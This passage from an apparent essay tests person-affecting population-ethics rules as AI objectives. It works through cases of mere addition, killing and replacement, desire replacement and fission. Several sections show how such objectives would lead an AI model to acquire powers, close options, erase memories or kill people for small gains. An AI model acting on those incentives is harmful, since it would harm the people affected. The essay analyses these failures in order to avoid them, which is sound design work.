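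Dasgupta's rule also does better than necessitarianism on the depletion test. Both options contain 20 people, so the first step eliminates depletion (710 against 1,000). An AI following the rule would still create the miserable workers, because the first step doesn't compare populations of different sizes and the second leaves the workers out. The designer could fix this by using V₁ or V₂ in the second step.

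A bigger weakness is that the first step applies only to outcomes with exactly equal numbers of people. If Z contained one extra person, the rule would no longer eliminate A+, and the agent would choose it. A more robust version eliminates an outcome when another is better according to every theory on a fixed list, such as the total view and the average view. Z would then eliminate A+ even with the extra person, because its total and average are both higher. A would survive because it has the highest average, and it would win the second step as before.

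Harm minimisation, which chooses the option with the smallest total shortfall, also selects A. The original people could have had 101, so A harms them by 1 million points in total. A+ harms the newcomers by 198 million, because each could have had 3, and Z harms the original people by 98 million.

Weak actualism permits only Z, even though it judges each option by counting only the people who would exist under that option. If the agent chooses A, only the original million count, and A+ would have been better for them. If it chooses A+, all 100 million count, and Z would have been better for them in total. If it chooses Z, the same 100 million count, and no other option would have been better for them in total.

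The 2023 journal version of Thomas's paper has a rule with the same result. It permits every undominated option, meaning every option that no other beats. One option beats another if it has higher total welfare and causes less harm, with harm measured as if those two options were the only ones available. A+ beats A, and Z beats A+. Z has a higher total than A but causes more harm, so neither beats the other. Z is therefore the only undominated option.

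This would happen with other numbers too. No option can beat the one with the highest total welfare, so the rule always permits whatever the total view would choose. Its person-affecting part can permit other options as well, but in Huemer's case it doesn't, because A+ beats A.

### Treating options like candidates in an election

Thomas's 2019 paper contains an earlier rule, drawn from voting theory. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most voters prefer x to y, most prefer y to z, and most prefer z to x. Some voting methods break such a cycle by using the size of each majority. Thomas replaces the size of the majority with the strength of the moral reasons for choosing one option over another, and applies Schulze's "beatpath" method.

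The agent first works out which option it ought to choose from each pair, and how strong the reasons are. It then links these verdicts into chains, where each step leads from one option to another that ought to be chosen over it. A chain is as strong as its weakest step. One option is beatpath-better than another if the strongest chain leading to it from the other is stronger than any chain going back. The agent may choose an option if no other option is beatpath-better than it.

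Thomas gives several formulas for the strength of reasons. On the "hard" version, good contingent lives can offset bad contingent lives but can't offset losses to people who exist in both options. There are no bad lives in Huemer's case, so only the welfare of people who exist in both options matters. Measured in millions of points, the strengths are:

- 1 for moving from A to A+
- 100 for moving from A+ to Z
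- 97 for moving from Z to A.

The only chain from A to Z goes through A+, so its strength is 1. The step from Z to A has a strength of 97, so A is beatpath-better than Z. A is also beatpath-better than A+, because the chain from A+ through Z to A has a strength of 97 and the step from A to A+ has a strength of 1. The agent therefore chooses A.

With three options in a cycle, the method in effect ignores the weakest step, so changing the numbers can change the result. If the original people had 201 each in A+ instead of 101, and everyone in Z had 4 instead of 3, the strengths would be 101, 100 and 96. The weakest step would then be from Z to A, so the agent would choose Z. The original people would end up with 4 each instead of 100, largely because the agent could have given them 201 in an outcome it rejected.

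On the "soft" version, good contingent lives can also offset, but not outweigh, losses to existing people. The newcomers' 297 million points in Z cancel the original people's loss of 97 million, so the agent may choose either A or Z when these are the only options. If A+ is also available, a chain leads from A to Z but none leads back, so the agent must choose Z.

Thomas finds the soft version more natural in one respect, because it would be puzzling if creating good lives could justify creating bad ones but couldn't justify harming people who already exist. But someone who adopted the restriction to protect existing people could take this as a reason to reject offsetting altogether.

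The main attraction of the voting approach is that the agent chooses any option that would win a straight choice against every other. Harm minimisation doesn't guarantee this, as Jacob Ross showed with another case involving Adam and Eve. Adam could live alone with welfare 10, both could live at 20, or Adam could have −200 and Eve 100. Putting both at 20 wins each straight choice. But it harms Eve by 80, because she could have had 100 in the third option, so harm minimisation leaves Adam alone at 10.

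The table shows what each rule selects from every pair of Huemer's outcomes and from all three together.

| Rule | A or A+ | A+ or Z | A or Z | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessitarianism | A+ | Z | A | A+ |
| Dasgupta's two steps | A+ | Z | A | A |
| Harm minimisation | A+ | Z | A | A |
| Weak actualism | A+ | Z | Either | Z |
| Thomas's undominated options | A+ | Z | Either | Z |
| Thomas's voting rule, hard version | A+ | Z | A | A |
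| Thomas's voting rule, soft version | A+ | Z | Either | Z |
| Total view | A+ | Z | Z | Z |

Weak actualism, the rule of undominated options and the soft voting rule all require the agent to choose Z, the larger, worse-off population, despite their person-affecting basis. With the altered numbers, the hard voting rule does too. Under Huemer's original numbers, none of these rules would require Z if the only other option were A. The requirement arises because A+, which the original people would have preferred to either, is also available.

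The three rules that require Z can also require something worse. Suppose Z instead gave the original people −100 each and the newcomers 4 each. The total would be 296 million, still more than the 200 million in A+. All three rules would again select Z, although a million people who could have had excellent lives would have lives worth not living.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if adding or removing other options never changes how two options compare. The total view satisfies it because each outcome has a fixed score. Every other rule in the table violates it. Necessitarianism selects Z over A+ when these are the only options, but selects A+ when A is also available. Dasgupta's rule selects A+ over A when these are the only options, but selects A when Z is also available. In both cases, adding an option that the agent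 doesn't choose changes which of the other two it chooses.

One reason to give up the principle is that it can't hold for anyone who accepts all three comparisons in the cycle. Whichever outcome the agent selects from the full set, the agent would have chosen one of the others over it if those two had been the only options. This only shows that the principle conflicts with the intuitions, so anyone who gives it up also needs to explain why an option the agent rejects should affect the choice between the others.

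Frick's explanation is that A+ becomes unjust when the agent could have chosen an equal outcome with more total welfare. Without that option, the newcomers could exist only with low welfare, and the agent has not withheld an outcome that would be better for all the worst-off people. Whether Z is available therefore matters to the newcomers' complaint, even if the agent has good reason not to choose it.

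This seems right about complaints, and Alice's case suggests that some dependence on options is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts neutrality. But in her case, the option that changes the verdict, Alice at 20, is permissible. Under Dasgupta's rule, the availability of Z makes A+ wrong even though Z is also wrong. Thornley points out that anyone who controls the available options could then force an agent's choice by adding wrong options, or expand what it may do by removing them.

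Even allowing verdicts to depend on the menu may not be enough to save the intuitions. Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, considers a weaker requirement called path independence. It allows an agent to divide a large set of options into smaller groups, discard the options that are impermissible within each group, and then choose from the rest. How the agent divides them must not affect the final answer. This permits the verdict on Alice but not the cycle:

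- An agent that compares A with A+ first keeps A+, then rejects it in favour of Z.
- An agent that compares A+ with Z first keeps Z, then rejects it in favour of A.
- An agent that compares A with Z first keeps A, then rejects it in favour of A+.

Stewart proves a more general result from two principles. The first is that adding people with good lives is always permissible when nobody else is affected. The second is that an equal outcome with higher total welfare must be chosen over an unequal one with the same number of people. If both hold and the order in which options are compared makes no difference, then for any population of excellent lives, it is permissible to choose some huge population with lives barely worth living instead. To avoid that conclusion, one must reject one of the principles or let the order matter.

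An AI might well compare its options in groups, since it could have too many to assess at once. If its objective's verdict depends on the order of comparison, whatever determines that order also determines how many people exist and how well they live. Stewart notes that this leaves a decision maker open to manipulation by whoever presents the options. Comparing all the options together removes the problem in principle, but the AI must then know every option before it can safely discard any.

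Stewart also worries that Frick's approach can fit any pattern of choices, including absurd ones, because every set of options may have its own ranking. Treating A+ as a different outcome whenever Z is available has a similar problem, unless there is some principle for deciding when two outcomes count as the same. These are good objections to a general appeal to context, but they have less force against Dasgupta's rule or harm minimisation, which specify exactly how the available options affect the verdict and rule out many patterns of choice. The particular way each rule makes the verdict depend on the options still needs to be justified.

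### How an unused option can remove a child from the count

Under necessitarianism, adding an option can change the verdict in one of the least defensible ways. Suppose an agent is dividing resources between a parent and a child who will be born whatever the agent does. Both are necessary people, so the agent adds up their welfare and favours the child. Now suppose the agent could also prevent the birth, which would leave the parent with a welfare of 40.

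| Option | Parent | Child | Score without the third option | Score with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the child | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Favour the parent | 51 | 20 | 71 | 51 |
| Prevent the birth | 40 | – | – | 40 |

The child doesn't exist in the third option, so she is now a contingent person and her welfare no longer counts. The agent switches to favouring the parent, who gains one point while the child loses ten. Being able to prevent the birth is enough to cause this switch, even though the agent never does so because that option is the worst by its own standard.

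Thornley calls this kind of result "Impairable-Life Acceptance". The child's loss should count for the same reason Bobby's did, since she exists in both options the agent takes seriously. V₁ and V₂ don't help, because they count contingent lives only when some of those lives are bad.

The other rules in the table of Huemer's outcomes all favour the child. Dasgupta's first step eliminates the option that favours the parent, because the same two people would have more welfare if the agent favoured the child. Harm minimisation favours the child because the parent would then lose only one point, whereas the child would lose ten if the agent favoured the parent. The problem therefore comes from leaving people out of the sum entirely because they are missing from one option, and a designer can drop necessitarianism without giving up the person-affecting restriction.

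A defender of necessitarianism might remove the worst option and recalculate, but this works here only because preventing the birth is so bad for the parent. Once the agent has ruled that out, the child is necessary again and the first option, which favours the child, is best. If preventing the birth left the parent at 50.5, the agent would instead begin by removing the option that favours the child, where the parent has 50. It would then compare 51 with 50.5 and favour the parent.

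### Why more power means fewer people count

A more general consequence follows by derivation from the necessitarian definition of the counted set, C. Adding another option, xₙ₊₁, removes anyone who is missing from it, so the counted set becomes

C′ = C ∩ P(xₙ₊₁).

C′ can't contain anyone who wasn't in C, so adding an option either shrinks the counted set or leaves it unchanged, and removing an option either enlarges it or leaves it unchanged. The more people an agent can prevent from existing, the fewer people a necessitarian objective counts. An agent that could prevent all future births would count nobody who doesn't exist yet, so in practice it would behave like a presentist.

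This undermines the main advantage of necessitarianism over presentism. In the case of the buried waste, if the agent becomes able to stop the isolated community from having children, the community's future members stop counting, and the agent may bury the waste under them for a trivial benefit to people alive now. Likewise, in the version of the depletion test where the same ten successors exist in both options, necessitarianism favours conserving, but if the agent could also prevent their births, depletion would score higher, by 510 to 500.

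An agent might also have a reason to acquire such a power even if it doesn't intend to use it. Suppose that today it can obtain the means to prevent the child's birth, and that tomorrow it will divide the resources. If the option set includes everything the agent could eventually do, the child is already contingent, so only the parent counts today. Without the power, the child will be necessary tomorrow and the agent will favour her, leaving the parent at 50. With the power, it will favour the parent, who will have 51. The agent should therefore obtain the power in order to stop its later self from counting the child, and would accept any loss to the parent of less than one point.

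The designer could define the option set more narrowly, as the outcomes the agent predicts will follow from each thing it can do now. The child will be born whether or not the agent obtains the power, so she counts today, and the agent refuses the power (80 against 71). But this definition creates the opposite problem for Dasgupta's rule. Suppose the agent can permanently close off Z today and will choose among the remaining outcomes tomorrow. If it leaves Z open, it will choose A, and if it closes Z, it will choose A+. It compares only those two results and prefers A+, because each existing person gains a point. So it closes Z, and the newcomers can no longer get the 3 points they could have had.

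An agent that compares complete plans and keeps to them has no reason to do this. It sees from the start that Z is available, rules out A+ and commits to A. But other people could still close options before the agent considers them, or give it powers that change who counts. Someone who stood to gain from the agent's decision could therefore influence it without altering the agent's objective.

### Whether value can depend on what someone could have chosen

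In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects to the idea that the value of an outcome depends on the available options. Suppose A, A+ and Z are three ways that life on a distant planet might turn out, and nobody can influence which one happens. A defender of the idea can't explain away the cycle by appealing to the options, because there are none. And if an extra happy person makes the world better when she comes into existence by chance, it is hard to see why she wouldn't when someone creates her.

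Mogensen gives another argument against neutrality as a claim about value, using four outcomes and four possible people. He thinks he got the argument from Thomas.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cora | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| K | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| L | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| M | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

K and L seem equally good, since each contains three people at the same welfare levels. For a utilitarian, M is at least as good as L, because both contain the same people and have a total welfare of 9. So if K were better than J, M would be too. But M differs from J only by adding Cora, who has a good life, and neutrality implies that adding her isn't an improvement. K therefore can't be better than J, even though K avoids Ben's miserable life and adds two good ones, a conclusion Mogensen finds absurd.

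A narrow view could reject the first step, because K and L contain different people. The more common reply is to stop treating the person-affecting view as a theory of value. Thomas agrees that "better than" is transitive and asks instead which option an agent ought to choose. On both of his formulas, the agent ought to choose K over J, because this prevents a bad life, and may choose either J or M. These verdicts don't imply a ranking of all four outcomes. Mogensen considers theories of obligation "a lot more plausible" than the claim that happy lives don't make the world better.

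This answers the objection about the distant planet, because nobody has an obligation to bring about something they can't influence. Whenever an agent can affect an outcome, it has options and the theory applies. But Stewart's result covers which choices are permissible as well as which outcomes are better, so the order of comparison can still matter.

The reply also means that the designer must give an agent that follows a theory of obligation a choice rule that considers the whole option set, because no fixed score for each outcome will work. Anyone who trains or audits the agent also needs to know which options it had. If they see only that the newcomers in A+ have a welfare of 1, they can't tell whether the agent chose correctly under Dasgupta's rule, because that also depends on whether it could have chosen Z.

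## Testing for killing and replacement

Every rule so far depends on the agent correctly identifying who exists in each outcome. If a designer gets this wrong, an objective meant to stop the agent from creating people for the sake of their welfare can allow it to kill people.

In an online discussion about whether AI safety techniques could formalise the person-affecting view, one participant summarised the view as "classical utilitarianism + indifference to creating/destroying people", but called this summary uninformed. The summary makes the easy mistake of treating destroying people like not creating them, even though someone who dies early loses the rest of her life and someone who never exists loses nothing.

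The mistake becomes dangerous if the agent compares only the people who are still alive in both futures. Suppose ten people each have a lifetime welfare of 50. The agent can kill one of them, leaving her with 20, and divide her resources among the other nine, raising them to 51 each.

| Who the agent counts | Total if it kills nobody | Total if it kills one person |
|---|---|---|
| Only the survivors | 450 | 459 |
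| Everyone who ever lives | 500 | 479 |

An agent that counts only the welfare of survivors will kill one of ten people for any gain to the other nine. It can then apply the same reasoning to those nine, and so on until one person is left.

Counting everyone who ever lives, as in Broome's timeless population, removes the error, because the victim stays in the sum and her loss of 30 points counts. The agent doesn't need to know how good her life had been up to then, since that adds the same amount to both totals.

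An objective based on preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Carl is alive in 2014. In one timeline someone kills him soon afterwards, and two new people are alive in 2024. In the other, Carl is still alive in 2024 and the two new people never exist. If the agent kills Carl and then judges the result by the preferences of the people alive in 2024, all of those people will prefer the timeline without him.

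The corrected sum still doesn't forbid killing. If each of the nine survivors gained four points instead of one, the total would be 506 and the agent would kill the tenth person. Preventing this would require a separate prohibition on killing.

### When there will be successors anyway

In the original replacement test, matching people across outcomes protected the victims, because the newcomers had no counterparts and their welfare couldn't make up for anyone's loss. Matching no longer protects the victims if a next generation will exist whatever the agent does.

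| Option | Existing people | Successors | Narrow total | Wide total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everyone live | 10 at 50 | 10 at 50 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Kill and replace | 10 at 20 | 10 different people at 90 | 200 | 1,100 |

An agent with a narrow objective refuses to kill, because it counts only the existing people. An agent with a wide objective matches the two sets of successors, finds that they gain 400 points while the existing people lose 300, and kills. Meacham's rule of minimising harm also selects the killing. So does Dasgupta's rule, because both options contain 20 people and its first step eliminates the option with the lower total. A neutral range doesn't change the result, since the populations are equal and the killing scores 100 points higher at every level in the range.

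The more successors there are, the less each must gain to justify the killing. With ten successors, each needs more than 80, but with a thousand successors in both options, each needs only more than 50.3.

This is a serious problem for wide views because it comes from the feature that made them attractive. They favour conserving resources because a large gain to successors can outweigh a small loss to existing people. An early death is a larger loss, but a large enough gain can outweigh it too. A designer could count losses to the same person at double weight. The agent would then refuse to kill in the case above, because the doubled loss of 600 exceeds the successors' gain of 400, and it would still conserve resources in the depletion test. But with 16 successors instead of ten, the gain would be 640, and the agent would kill again.

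In *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, McMahan (2025) defends giving existing people this kind of priority. Saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80 provides 60 years of good life, and so does creating someone who will live to 60, but it is hard to believe that the reasons to do each are equally strong. But McMahan accepts that if the priority is only a matter of weight, a large enough number of new people could still justify killing one existing person. This is one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism and accepting constraints on killing.

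### Eleven trillion artificial minds

Michael St Jules tested many of the same rules on a much larger case, in which artificial minds can replace humanity. The agent chooses between three futures.

| Future | 8 billion current humans | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | – |
| Serving minds | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion at 1 each |
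| Replacement | 10 each, because they die early | – | 11 trillion at 10,000 each |

In the replacement future, the agent kills the current humans and their descendants are never born. Ten trillion of the artificial minds are the same ones that would have served humans, and the other trillion take the place of those descendants. None of the artificial minds is an upload of a human mind.

| Rule | Future it selects |
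|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | Serving minds |
| Dasgupta's rule, comparing equal numbers | Humans only |
| Dasgupta's rule, fully wide version | Replacement |
| Harm minimisation | Replacement |
| Weak actualism | Replacement |
| Thomas's undominated options | Replacement |
| Thomas's voting rule | Replacement |
| Total view and average view | Replacement |

Dasgupta's rule first eliminates the future with serving minds, because the replacement future has the same number of people, 11.008 trillion, but far more welfare. It then selects whichever remaining future is best for the current humans, the only people who exist in all three futures.

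The fully wide version changes that second step by also counting the average welfare of contingent people, multiplied by the smallest number of contingent people in any future (1 trillion). Replacement then scores about 10,000 trillion, compared with 1,008 trillion for the future with only humans.

St Jules says that a fully narrow version of Dasgupta's rule would also choose the future with only humans, but this seems to be a slip. That version eliminates a future only if another with exactly the same people is better, and the serving minds and replacement futures contain different people. It would therefore keep the serving minds future and choose it, as necessitarianism does.

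Presentism and necessitarianism protect current humans, but they also select a future in which 10 trillion minds spend lives barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, serving humans. Those minds could have had a welfare of 10,000 each. Adding the penalty for bad contingent lives makes no difference, because a life with a welfare of 1 is not bad. If each mind had a welfare of −1, V₁ would reject the arrangement, since the minds' total loss of 10 trillion would exceed the 8 trillion that current humans gain. V₂ would still accept it, because the happiness of future humans would offset the minds' misery.

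St Jules doesn't find the replacement future obviously wrong. People today should make some sacrifices for future generations even when those sacrifices change who is born, and he asks why it should matter whether the future people are humans or artificial minds. But he also thinks replacement may be too unfair to current humans, and leans towards a rule like Dasgupta's.

As in the original replacement test, even on the total view it would be better to let the current humans live out their lives at 1,000 if the agent could still create all 11 trillion minds. But killing the humans would lower the total by only 7.92 trillion points, so a wide objective would rank killing them higher if doing so raised each artificial mind from 10,000 to just 10,000.73.

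### The replaceability debate

Philosophers call this problem replaceability, and some of the earliest arguments about it concerned farm animals. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating meat, writing that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, sets out the argument that killing an animal is acceptable if another takes its place and has a life as pleasant as the first would have gone on to have. A total utilitarian must accept this in principle, because on that view animals are rather like receptacles for pleasure, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can go into another. Someone who counts only beings who will exist regardless of the choice can reject the argument.

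Singer points out that if creating happy animals is good, we should presumably fit as many happy beings on the planet as possible, which could mean eliminating almost all humans to make room for a larger number of small animals. He adds that the same argument would justify breeding cloned humans for their organs, with minds engineered never to develop beyond infancy, provided they lived happily and died painlessly.

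In 1984 Dale Jamieson described a version that covers the whole human population, as Armstrong's does. Knutsson (2019) uses this to answer the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. Critics say the theory would require us to destroy the world, given the chance, because that would end all suffering. Knutsson calls this the world destruction argument and replies that ordinary utilitarianism has implications at least as bad. In one of his cases, someone can kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines that have slightly more total welfare. In another, the victims live in a paradise with no suffering.

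Knutsson thinks the killings that ordinary utilitarianism can require are harder to defend, because people sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse but rarely to create more happiness. That seems right, but an AI designer would want to avoid both kinds of killing.

A person-affecting objective can avoid replacement and still lead to world destruction. Suppose ten existing people with welfare 50 each will have a thousand descendants, 950 with welfare 60 and 50 with welfare −10. The agent can prevent those births only by killing the ten, who would then have welfare 20 each. Under V₁, letting everyone live scores 0, because the 50 bad lives cancel the existing people's 500 points, while killing the ten scores 200. V₂ avoids this because the good future lives offset the bad ones, so letting everyone live scores 500.

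#### Whether a desire to live prevents replacement

Singer was a preference utilitarian when he wrote *Taking Life*, and he argued that self-aware beings aren't replaceable because they want to go on living. Killing one frustrates that desire, and creating someone else doesn't satisfy it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh a desire to live, new preferences created for the purpose should be able to as well.

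Singer answered that creating a preference and then satisfying it has no value in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because we have plenty of water. An unsatisfied preference is like a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. But nobody satisfies every desire, so on this view every life leaves some debit and it would be better if none of us had been born. To avoid that conclusion, Singer added a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences and makes a universe of rich, happy lives better than one with no sentient life.

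McMahan argues that this addition undoes the defence. If the independent value of a new life can outweigh the desires it will leave unsatisfied, enough of that value can also outweigh one person's desire to go on living. If it can't outweigh those unsatisfied desires, creating anyone is wrong. Singer had already conceded part of this in a 2011 reply to critics on the National Humanities Center website. He said that credits can outweigh debits, and that he meant his argument to show only that an equally good new life doesn't make up for a killing.

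McMahan concludes that preference utilitarianism has no advantage here over theories that count happiness. The protection for existing beings comes from a theory's narrow, person-affecting form. He still rejects that form, partly because it gives no reason not to create someone who would be miserable. A designer can fix this by using V₁ or V₂, but the objective then has their problems too.

*Against Animal Replaceability* argues that a new life can compensate for a killing only if it is a consequence of that killing, whereas it actually results from two successive acts, killing one animal and creating another. This argument might restrain an agent that judges each act separately, but it gives little protection against one that evaluates whole plans, because killing and creating are then parts of the same option.

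### How much a death takes away

So far, we have measured the harm of a death as the difference between the victim's lifetime welfare with and without it. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, objects that this makes the moment just after someone begins to exist the worst time to die, because that is when the most life lies ahead. Death would then be a greater misfortune for a fetus than for a young adult.

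On McMahan's alternative, how much a being loses by dying depends both on how good its future would have been and on how strongly its present mind is connected to its future mind. The connections include memories, lasting beliefs and traits of character, and desires that the being will later satisfy. A fetus has almost none of these, so it loses very little. McMahan gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

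L = Σ rₜ bₜ, summed over every future time t the being would have lived to see,

where L is the loss, bₜ is the welfare the being would have had at time t, and rₜ is the strength of its connection to itself at that time, from 0 to 1.

This matters for a person-affecting objective because a being can be necessary and still have weak ties to its own future. Suppose an agent can kill ten such beings, each of whom would lose 30 points of lifetime welfare, to benefit ten other existing people by 4 points each. If the objective counts lifetime welfare, the killing loses 300 points and gains 40, so the agent refuses. If the objective instead weights the losses by rₜ, and rₜ is 0.1 throughout, the loss falls to 30 and the agent kills them.

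A person-affecting objective can therefore protect beings with weak ties to their own future, but only if it measures the harm of death by its effect on lifetime welfare. The designer would then have to accept that the earliest deaths are the worst, which McMahan finds implausible. An AI may have to deal with unfamiliar kinds of mind, and overestimating what some of them lose by dying seems safer than underestimating it.

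Singer distinguishes more sharply than McMahan between self-aware beings and beings that are conscious but not self-aware. He thinks the second group may be replaceable because they have no desires about their future. If someone killed them in their sleep and replaced them, it would make no difference from their point of view. One respondent to Singer's chapter doubted that many animals fit this description, because a cow walking towards greener grass has a desire that she can satisfy only by staying alive, even if she has no concept of life or death.

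According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), Singer once suggested applying the total view to beings who aren't self-aware and counting self-aware beings only if they will exist anyway. He later dropped the idea. An AI with this objective would again have an incentive to make existing people worse off in order to create new beings. For example, it would take 100 points of welfare from existing people to create eleven contented sheep with 10 points each.

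An agent that used McMahan's measure could also reduce the loss it assigns to killing someone by first erasing her memories. If it assessed the killing only after the erasure, a loss of 30 might become a loss of 3. To prevent this, the objective would have to count the erasure itself as a loss, because it cuts the person off from a future she had reason to care about.

The measure would also weaken the agent's reason not to damage new minds. McMahan discusses an injury to a fetus that lowers its lifetime welfare from 1,300 to 1,000 and changes the whole course of its life, so that the child grows up with different friends and ambitions and may never have reason to regret the injury. He concludes that the injury is much like creating a worse-off person instead of a better-off one. He still thinks the injury is seriously wrong, but a narrow objective that adopted his account would give it little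 weight.

McMahan accepts that weak psychological ties to its future self reduce a being's interest in future benefits much more than its interest in avoiding extreme pain. Someone who knew that she was about to lose all her memories, and that her body would then be tortured, would still have reason to fear the torture. An objective could therefore discount the good life that a being with weak ties loses by dying and still count its suffering in full.

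*Person-moment affecting views* discusses the most extreme version, in which the restriction applies to moments of people's lives instead of whole people. Alice now and Alice five seconds from now would then be different beings, and the later Alice would exist only if the agent let her. Under a strict restriction, the agent would have no reason to keep anyone alive for the sake of their future welfare.

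### Replacing desires instead of people

An agent can also leave someone alive and replace what she cares about. St Jules adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines himself married to Sam, close to his friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science. The pill would make him happier over his whole life, but he doesn't want to take it.

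Suppose Arneson's existing desires would give him a welfare of 50. With the pill, he would get 20 from those desires before they disappeared and 40 from the new one, for a total of 60. A person-affecting objective favours giving him the pill, because the same person exists either way and has more welfare with it. Parfit described a starker case, in which someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and then supplies the doses for life. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, this makes your life go better.

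St Jules proposes applying the restriction to desires, so that the agent has reason to satisfy people's existing desires but not to create new ones in order to satisfy them. The agent then compares 50 with 20 and leaves Arneson alone. This remedy may matter more for artificial minds, because reprogramming them could be much easier than changing a human mind in this way.

Deciding which desires should count is harder. One commenter noted that if only present desires count, the agent will ignore changes that will happen naturally. If the agent counts the desires a person would have without its intervention, it has no reason to stop Arneson from swallowing the pill by mistake. Richard Yetter Chappell added that some replacement is clearly good, as when children develop new interests. He would allow a change if the gain in welfare outweighed the loss of identity.

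McMahan's criticism of Singer's ledger also applies here. We begin life with no desires, so if satisfying new ones could never be good for us, nobody's life could be worth living. St Jules replies that a child's brain already determines much of what the child would enjoy, and that these dispositions can count before the child has the desires. That is a reasonable answer for children, but it doesn't help with an artificial mind whose dispositions the agent also chooses.

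## Testing for copying and splitting of people who already count

A person-affecting objective gives an agent no reason to create people for the sake of their welfare, but the agent may be able to turn one existing person into many. Philosophers call this fission. In the standard case, which Parfit made famous, surgeons divide your brain and transplant the halves into two new bodies. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have your memories, character and plans.

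*Fission and Personal Identity over Time* (Merricks, 1997) quotes the three possibilities Parfit saw if you were split into two people, Lefty and Righty, by transplants: you don't survive, you survive as one of them, or you survive as both. None of these seems right. Lefty and Righty are different people, so you can't be both, and there is no reason to think you are one rather than the other. But if only one transplant had worked, you would apparently have survived, and it is hard to see why you would die because the other worked too.

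Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. Your relation to Lefty is the same whether or not Righty exists, so it must contain whatever makes ordinary survival worth having. The same is true of your relation to Righty. So splitting is much better for you than dying, even if neither of them is you.

No surgeon can do this, but Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* mentions patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the brain's hemispheres. Experimenters showed them two objects, one in each half of the visual field. The patients could find only the object on the left by touch, but when asked what they had picked, they named the one on the right.

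Fission would be much easier for a mind running on a computer. Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) point out in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* that a digital person could easily split into many, each of whom could split again. Ten rounds of doubling would turn one person into 1,024.

### One person into a hundred

Suppose Nora, whom the objective counts, will have a welfare of 50 from now on if the agent leaves her alone. The agent can instead split her into 100 successors with a welfare of 30 each.

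| Successors who count as Nora | Score if the agent leaves her alone | Score if it splits her |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 | 3,000 |
| None | 50 | 0 |
| One | 50 | 30 |

If all the copies count, the incentive for mass creation returns. A necessitarian agent normally won't create the hundred newcomers when doing so makes existing people worse off, because the newcomers are contingent people. But if the agent made them by copying one of the ten existing people, and every copy counted as her, creating them would score 1,400, compared with 500 for not creating them.

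If none of the successors count, splitting Nora is as bad as killing her, even if each successor would have a welfare of 1,000. If only one counts, the designer needs a way to pick which one. Suppose one successor would have a welfare of 130 and the other 99 would have 29 each. The agent should then split Nora if the successor with 130 counts as her, but not if one of the others does, even though all 100 have the same claim to be Nora.

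### Thornley's fission dilemma

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that every answer to this question damages person-affecting views. Thornley uses the example of a person called Anna, whose score covers her life until she splits or dies.

| | No Split | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | – | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | – | 100 | 10 | 60 |

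The first test is a choice between No Split and Split A. If both Lefty and Righty are "extra", meaning that their welfare gets less weight or none, Anna seems to lose 10 points by splitting. Strict views therefore forbid Split A, and more lenient ones permit the agent to refuse it. But Split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty existed, Anna would have gone on to a wonderful life, and adding Righty takes nothing away from her. An agent that refuses Split A rejects an outcome that is better for the one person who exists either way and good for everyone else.

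Treating only Lefty as extra, or only Righty, is arbitrary, because the two halves of Anna's brain could be alike in every relevant respect. A compromise gives Lefty and Righty half weight each, on the grounds that each is half-extra, or that one is extra and it is indeterminate which. This permits Split A, which scores 170 against 80.

Splits B and C show what is wrong with the compromise. Split B seems better for Anna than No Split, because her 10 points followed by Lefty's 90 make 100, compared with 80 in No Split, and Righty's existence does her no harm. Split C seems better for her than Split B, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally. So Split C is better for her than No Split. But at half weight Split C scores only 70, so the agent refuses it.

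The remaining answer is that neither Lefty nor Righty is extra. This respects Anna's interests, but the view then faces a version of each problem that it was supposed to avoid:

- Suppose everyone is about to begin a wonderful life, and the agent can immediately split each of them into a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. If there are enough successors, the agent must do it. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission.
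- If a new successor would have slightly more welfare than the agent could give an existing person, the agent must create the successor. It could have to split one happy person instead of relieving someone else's suffering.
- Suppose people reproduce a little like amoebae, splitting every 70 years, so that everyone in the far future is a successor of someone alive now. The present generation must then give up almost everything that makes life good for a tiny increase in the chance of a long future.

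In the third case, Thornley assumes 8 billion people today and 10¹⁷ wonderful future stretches of life, and says that an increase of eight in ten million would be enough to require the sacrifice. This seems to be a slip, because 8 billion divided by 10¹⁷ is eight in a hundred million, which makes the demand ten times stronger.

Thornley concludes that the apparent advantages of person-affecting views largely disappear, leaving the problems that only they have. A defender could blame the assumption that welfare simply adds up, or that we must do whatever is best. But a total utilitarian could drop those assumptions too and escape the same problems.

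#### Whether splitting is as bad as creating

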